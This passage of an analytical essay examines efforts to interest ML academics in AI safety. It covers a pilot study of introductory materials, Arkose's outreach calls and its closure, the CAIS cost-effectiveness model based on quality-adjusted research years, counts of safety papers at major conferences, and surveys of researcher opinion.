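Gates helped to test such preferences in a pilot study, *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* About 28 randomly selected authors from NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR rated eight introductions to AI safety from 1 to 7 on how much they liked each one, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was. The opening essays of *More Is Different for AI*, by the Berkeley ML researcher Jacob Steinhardt, ranked first, followed by a talk by Gates about the interviews and an essay by the language processing researcher Sam Bowman. A talk by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith on power-seeking AI ranked last, just below an essay by Ajeya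 Cotra of Open Philanthropy, although both were popular among effective altruists. Participants complained about philosophical approaches, speculation and an emphasis on fear, and asked for empirical evidence and the views of AI researchers.

The broad pattern is plausible and agrees with Hobbhahn's experience, but the exact order means little. The average rating for liking was 5.7 for Steinhardt and 5.4 for Gates. A commenter calculated that if readers really liked the two equally, a gap at least that large would appear by chance about 29% of the time. Everyone also read the material in the same order and could see who wrote it, so the ratings may partly reflect the reading order and the authors' reputations.

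Another commenter noticed that the two least popular pieces were perhaps the most direct about existential risk. The study measured whether people liked a text, and ML researchers can like a text because it leaves out the part they find hardest to believe. Researchers attracted by such a text might then drift away from existential risk, as Hendrycks and Woodside feared. A different reader objected that the exercise assumed the arguments were correct and treated disagreement as a matter of presentation. Gates replied that the interviews had examined researchers' reasons for disagreeing.

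### Arkose's calls

The interviews persuaded Gates that individual conversations worked but needed care. Gates worried that young effective altruists saw researchers as "young, influenceable proto-EAs", when people with established careers have settled views and change them only through real discussion. Arkose was an attempt to hold many such discussions. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2023-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2023) listed $683,000 for it. In *Offering AI safety support calls for ML professionals*, Gates described a team of three that advised professors, doctoral students and engineers who were fairly new to the subject.

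Each week Arkose wrote to 200 to 500 people from its database, and 2.3% responded. From December 2023 to June 2025 its staff held calls with 311 people. Cold emails to authors at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR led to 179 of these calls, and most of the rest came through referrals or direct applications. The average call lasted 37 minutes, and 96% of people had only one. The caller introduced the catastrophic risks, discussed research directions close to the person's own field, and suggested jobs or grants. Afterwards Arkose could introduce people to one of 41 expert advisers, and 114 people set goals for Arkose to check on.

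Arkose judged that 46% of the people who joined calls after a cold email had no prior knowledge of AI safety, and that another 25% had heard only vague arguments. It often helped to show academics that AI safety was a legitimate field whose papers appeared at leading conferences and whose researchers could win grants. Staff told professors about open funds that suited their work, so they could take up a safety project without abandoning their research group's direction.

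People who came by other routes often already knew more about AI safety. Brad Knox, a research associate professor of computer science, had realised before he spoke to Gates that his interests resembled those of the alignment community. In a testimonial for Arkose, he wrote that a few calls and emails gave him an overview of the field and its funding, and that the effect had been "immense".

Of the 311 people who took a call, 52% gave feedback straight afterwards, and 78% of these said the call had accelerated their involvement in AI safety. That is about 126 people, or 41% of everyone called. The true share could be higher, because some people who did not fill in the form may also have benefited, or lower, because respondents had just talked to someone who wanted to help them and were predicting what they would do. Arkose sent another form six months later and reported that people had taken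 various concrete steps, but it kept much of its impact analysis private.

The size of the acceleration matters as much as the number of people. Arkose published an earlier set of 86 responses when it had made 161 calls. About 53 people expected to get involved up to three months sooner, 12 expected to get involved three to twelve months sooner, and three reported a significant change of trajectory. If each person gained the midpoint of their range, the 53 gained about 80 months in total and the 12 gained 90. Most of the benefit may therefore have come from a small minority of calls, perhaps above all from those with the three people whose plans changed.

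Arkose considered it a great outcome to speed up a professor's involvement in AI safety by one to three months. This is reasonable if the professor would have entered the field anyway and a short call brings the whole research group in sooner. But "involvement" can also mean reading papers or applying for a grant, and a professor who does those things a month earlier may never produce any safety research.

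### The closure, and the risk of putting people off

In 2024 Gates moved to the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, and Victoria Brook took over as Arkose's executive director. The following year Arkose began to run out of money. It asked for $200,000, which with its remaining funds would have paid for another year and 300 to 800 calls. Several funders said it nearly met their standard for a grant, but none of the major funders it approached provided the money, and Arkose closed.

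Funders had money for field-building. Coefficient Giving's team for this work gave away more than $150 million in 2025, according to *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, an article by one of its grantmakers. Funders gave Arkose little explanation for its rejections, and often none. Brook suggested that they might have feared that poor outreach would make senior researchers less interested in AI safety, but stressed that this was a guess. The grantmaker's article lists alienating potential sympathisers as one way field-building can do harm, though it concludes that the benefits have probably been much larger. Funders may equally have doubted that a single short call achieved much.

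The danger of putting people off is greater with senior researchers because there are few of them and they influence others. Unlike a student who quietly leaves an introductory course, a professor who dislikes a call may warn students and colleagues away from the subject. Krueger wrote that some claims endorsed on LessWrong had already led established researchers to see its users as confident and ignorant, at "the peak of 'mount stupid'".

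Gates's interviews are somewhat reassuring, since 95% of the people Gates emailed months later replied, which they probably would not have done if the conversation had offended them. But Gates was a friendly Stanford postdoc who knew the arguments well and dropped questions when people became frustrated, and a less skilful caller might do worse. Arkose's feedback may miss dissatisfied people, because 48% of those it called left none. Arkose also did not measure how its invitations, which it personalised only slightly, affected the opinions of the roughly 98% of recipients who never responded.

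## Estimates of the effect, and the position in 2026

CAIS commissioned a model to estimate how much safety research its events for ML researchers produced relative to their cost. *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research*, published in July 2023, reports the results for the workshop, the social and the Trojan Detection Challenge.

### The quality-adjusted research year

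The model measures benefit in quality-adjusted research years (QARYs). One QARY is a year of full-time research (2,000 hours) that a research scientist of average ability does now, at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness. Other research counts for more or less according to several weights:

- **Role:** a scientist counts as 1, a professor as 10, and an engineer or doctoral student as 0.1. An hour of a professor's research is therefore worth 100 hours of a doctoral student's, although the modellers expected the average student to be worth about 0.67 after graduating, because some become professors.
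- **Ability:** 1 is the average for the ML community.
- **Relevance:** adversarial robustness counts as 1, research on Trojans as 10, and work with little bearing on safety as 0.
- **Time:** research done next year counts 20% less than research done this year, because early researchers have more influence on a young field.

The model also allows for changes in productivity over a career and for the chance that someone leaves AI. For each participant it calculates

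QARYs = role × ability × ∫₀⁶⁰ (labour × relevance × productivity × time discount × probability of staying in AI) dt

with and without the programme. The difference is the benefit.

The modellers illustrated this with a programme that reaches 100 researchers for $100,000. Each would otherwise spend 60 years on topics irrelevant to safety, and the programme gives each a 1% chance of working on adversarial robustness instead. The example assumes that all of them are average scientists who never leave AI or become less productive, and it ignores the time discount. The gain is 60 × 0.01 = 0.6 QARYs per researcher and 60 QARYs for the group, or 600 QARYs per $1 million.

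The estimates for the real events use the full set of weights:

| Programme | Cost | QARYs gained | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS social | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
| NeurIPS workshop | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Trojan Detection Challenge | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| Funding a scientist for one year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| Funding a doctoral student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |

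The scientist and the doctoral student are hypothetical. Both have ten times the average ability, switch from work irrelevant to AI safety to research on Trojans, and stop when their funding ends.

The events do well mainly because they are cheap, at about $15 per head for the social, $200 for the workshop and $300 for the competition. The social and the workshop also drew many professors, whereas the competition drew many engineers, whom the modellers did not expect to change their research afterwards.

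These averages are a poor guide to what more money would achieve. CAIS could not usefully spend $1 million on a party, for example. The modellers estimated that a workshop with $75,000 less in prizes would still produce 250 QARYs. By that estimate, the last $75,000 added 110 QARYs, or about 1,500 per $1 million, which is less than half the workshop's average.

### The assumed change of topic

Nearly all the benefit of the social comes from what people work on afterwards. A reader who examined the model's code found that the social raised the average relevance of an attendee's research from about 0.21 to 0.26, which is equivalent to one attendee in 200 moving permanently from irrelevant work to research on Trojans. With the code's average attendance of about 312, the social needed to produce the equivalent of one or two such moves.

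Such an effect is not implausible for a social event attended by many professors, but nobody counted how many participants moved into AI safety. The modellers asked people with experience of the events to guess what participants worked on before and after, then adjusted the answers. They called their assumptions "first-pass guesses" and said this was not a robust way to estimate such an important number. They recommended that future studies compare participants' research records with those of a control group.

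If the benefit is proportional to the change of topic, the estimates for the workshop and the social would stay above the funded scientist's even if the assumed change were several times too large. The workshop's estimate falls to the scientist's when the change is about 19 times smaller than assumed (3,300 ÷ 170). The social's does so when the change is about 170 times smaller, which would mean roughly one convert per hundred socials. The competition's estimate is only 2.3 times the scientist's, so a much smaller error would remove its advantage. The change could also be negative. If a social deters as many future safety researchers as it attracts, its net benefit is zero.

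The report also appeared on the EA Forum and LessWrong, where readers focused on this assumption. The reader who had examined the code was surprised that a social could make people's research a quarter more relevant, or produce about half a QARY per attendee. They also pointed out that the code divided one total by 400 attendees, although the average was 312. A reader of the companion report, *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research*, could not find in the code the tenfold difference in ability that the modellers had described.

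On LessWrong, another reader asked how the modellers had estimated the number of conversions. One modeller explained the guesswork and agreed it was far from perfect, but argued that the ranking of the events did not depend much on it, because the assumed changes of topic differed between events by a factor of only about two, while costs per participant differed by a factor of about twenty. The reader replied that the ranking would obviously change if workshops converted 100 times as many people as socials.

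There is reason to doubt that the social and the workshop had such similar effects. The model's attendance figures include anyone who stayed at the social for more than five minutes, but only those at the workshop who attended at least one complete presentation. Someone who listens to a talk on safety seems more likely to change research topic than someone who stops briefly at a social. The model gives good reason to try cheap events, but it cannot show that these events worked.

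### Safety research at the main conferences

Leech predicted in 2020 that many more academics would work on safety, and conference programmes suggest that they now do. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* used a language model to classify 55,794 papers accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, based on their titles and abstracts. Safety papers rose from 9 in 2019 (0.3% of the total) to 999 in 2026 (8.3%), although the 2026 figures exclude NeurIPS. The share was only 1.5% in 2023, then rose to 4.2% in 2024 and 6.1% in 2025. The paper put work on fairness, truthfulness and the reliability of narrower systems in other categories.

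*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) found a similar result across ten conferences, including several on language processing and AI ethics. Safety's share of papers rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, overtaking that of ethics. The agreement is reassuring, but both projects used language models to judge titles and abstracts, so they may share some errors.

One visitor had a very different impression. *My trip to NeurIPS 2025* describes about half a dozen safety posters at the main event, or 0.1% of the total, and much livelier discussion at workshops and side events. The systematic counts are better evidence, because the visitor thought safety belonged under "Social Applications" and could easily have missed papers on interpretability or on training language models elsewhere in the hall.

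It is harder to say whether all these papers help with the risks that worried Hendrycks. Interpretability is the largest topic over the whole period, with 657 papers, followed by alignment training with 457 and adversarial robustness with 298. Only 34 papers concern scheming and deception, and nine concern control, which aims to prevent harm even from a misaligned model. Researchers often publish such work outside the main conferences, so these counts miss some of it. The project did not score papers for relevance to existential risk, because language models judged this poorly and people sometimes disagreed about it. Leech had the same difficulty with his overlap term.

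Some of the growth may also be a change of vocabulary. Hobbhahn had found academics willing to redescribe their existing research as safety, and a classifier given only abstracts may count the redescribed research as new work. AI-generated papers add to the problem. Submissions to a workshop on mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside a model, more than doubled in the seven months before ICML 2026. The workshop's chairs, who are experts in the subject, often read an abstract three times without understanding what it contributed.

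Silva and Oduro object to the direction of the growth. They found that 94% of safety papers relied on automated metrics and only 11% mentioned direct harms to society, compared with 78% of ethics papers. Eight of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race. They argue that the usual definition of safety treats extinction as a catastrophe and racism as a lesser problem of bias. Hendrycks and Woodside would probably welcome the automated metrics, since they wanted safety problems that researchers could score. The criticism shows that some academics understand the case for AI safety but reject its priorities, so better explanations of alignment may not persuade them.

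Most of the new papers come from outside the organisations that set out to build the field. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* also searched papers for affiliations with, or acknowledgements of, a list of safety organisations, fellowships and funders. It found a link in five of the nine papers from 2019, but in only 150 of the 954 it could check from 2026. The search missed perhaps a tenth of affiliations, far too few to change this conclusion.

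Headcounts of the safety field miss many people who publish safety research. Organisations and university groups that specialise in technical safety had the equivalent of roughly 620 full-time researchers in 2025, about double the 2022 estimate of 300. About 130 of them were in university groups. An academic who works on technical safety objected that such counts leave out people who do safety research but don't describe themselves as part of the field.

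### What researchers think

Surveys show a less dramatic change than the paper counts do, partly because the surveys are older. *2022 AI expert survey results* reports that 69% of the researchers who responded wanted society to give AI safety research more priority, up from 49% in 2016.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people, mostly academics. Of these, 77% thought technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% thought people generally overstated those risks, so some respondents must have held both views. Only 17% thought safety work often slowed progress and wasted time.

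Among the academics, 70% knew at least a little about the alignment problem. In Gates's interviews three years earlier, only 41% had heard of AI alignment. The samples differ, but awareness plausibly increased after ChatGPT. More specialised ideas were less well known. Of all Field's respondents, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence, the idea behind Gates's argument about instrumental incentives, or knew only its name.

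Field found that people who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to think others overstated the risks, and suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research. The correlation was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation, and it could arise because worried people read more about the subject. To test the effect of reading directly, Field gave each person one of four short texts, including an excerpt by Stuart Russell and, for comparison, a magazine article that did not mention AGI. Opinions barely moved, and the differences between the texts were not statistically significant. Only 87 people got past this stage, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect, but it does not support the idea that a short introduction is enough to change people's minds.

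In a larger survey, more than 4,000 researchers told O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues what worried them most (*What are AI researchers worried about?*, 2026). Only 3% named existential risk, which did not reach the top ten concerns, according to RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* This is compatible with Field's 77%, because a person can take a danger seriously without considering it the greatest one. It does suggest that many of the academics who now write safety papers have other reasons for doing so. The survey took place in the summer of 2024, before reasoning models appeared (Tech Brew, *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society*, 2025), so it is a poor guide to opinion in late 2026.

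### What caused the growth

The timing does not distinguish the effect of outreach from that of the main rival explanation, the arrival of much more capable models. Papers at the 2024 conferences mostly came from projects that began in 2023 or early 2024, after both the CAIS workshop at NeurIPS and the release of ChatGPT during the same conference. In the following months, academics could use powerful language models, read about their failures in the news, and see leading scientists sign CAIS's Statement on AI Risk, so public attention was itself partly a result of field-building.

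The topics of the new papers suggest that the models were the larger cause. Red-teaming, in which researchers try to make a model misbehave, accounts for 286 papers, and safeguards against misuse account for another 199. Widely used chatbots gave academics systems to attack, and companies had a commercial reason to stop the attacks. Researchers can work on these problems without having met a field-builder. Safety research was also growing before the outreach described here. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) found that safety publications had been increasing since 2016 and attributed part of the increase to the development and use of deep learning. Researchers' support for safety work had also risen by 2022.

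The scale of the direct outreach supports the same conclusion. Roughly 126 people credited Arkose with accelerating their involvement. Even if all of them later wrote a safety paper, they could have led only a modest part of the increase in such papers.

The shortage of papers with links to safety organisations is weaker evidence against outreach than it looks. A professor who takes up safety after a workshop has no reason to thank the organisers in a paper three years later. Hendrycks's plan was for safety to become an ordinary part of ML, and if it succeeded, most safety papers would come from people with no connection to CAIS. But the same papers would appear if the plan had failed and researchers had taken up safety because of ChatGPT.

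Asya, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, gives more credit to outreach. She says her team's surveys and conversations suggest that earlier field-building had large and predictable effects on people who now work on AI safety. Unlike paper counts, this evidence includes people's own accounts of what influenced them. However, they may misremember, and her team funds field-building. The evidence also concerns people working on risks from AI, and may not apply to the much larger number of academics who write an occasional safety paper.

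Philanthropic money probably explains only a small part of the growth directly. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) appears in the acknowledgements of 120 of the roughly 2,300 safety papers, or about 5%. No other philanthropic funder appears in more than ten. These figures exclude government grants and companies' own spending, which may matter much more. The most likely explanation is that capable models and their failures created most of the interest, and that outreach helped some academics act on it sooner or choose better problems. Nobody has measured how much outreach helped.

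### Speed and computing power

Even academics who are fully committed to safety may work too slowly to help. A doctorate often takes five years and a paper can spend months in review, while companies release new models several times a year. A model may be out of use by the time academics finish a careful study of it. Universities also have much less computing power than companies, and most academics cannot examine a company's model before its release.

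The best recent reply is that companies leave important work undone. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) counted 438 papers from universities and 255 from companies on the safety and reliability of generative AI between January 2020 and March 2025. The companies concentrated on alignment and on testing models, and gave little attention to risks after deployment. Academics can study how a released model affects its users without the computing power needed to train it. They can also work on benchmarks, which Hendrycks and Woodside valued for their durability.

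Some academics also work with the companies. Google DeepMind researchers appear on 107 of the safety papers in *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, but DeepMind was the main organisation behind only 42. Such collaboration can give outsiders some of the expertise they lack, but the objection still applies to research that requires changing how the largest models are trained, which academics can usually do only if a company lets them.

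Rapid progress also strengthens the case for recruiting established researchers instead of students. In the CAIS models, a group at a leading university produced 140 QARYs per $1 million and stipends for undergraduate researchers produced 340, far below the workshop's 3,300. A student entering the third year of a degree needs about eight more years to finish a doctorate. At a discount of 20% a year, six years of research then are worth only one year now, because 0.8⁸ is about 1/6. Somebody who expects safety research to become 20% more valuable each year, perhaps because it needs better models to study, would value 0.23 years of research then as much as one year now. Under that assumption, the stipends can be more cost-effective than the workshop.

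The advantage of established researchers depends on how soon they change topic. At the same 20% discount, if a professor must first spend three years finishing work for existing grants, the research that follows is worth about half as much.
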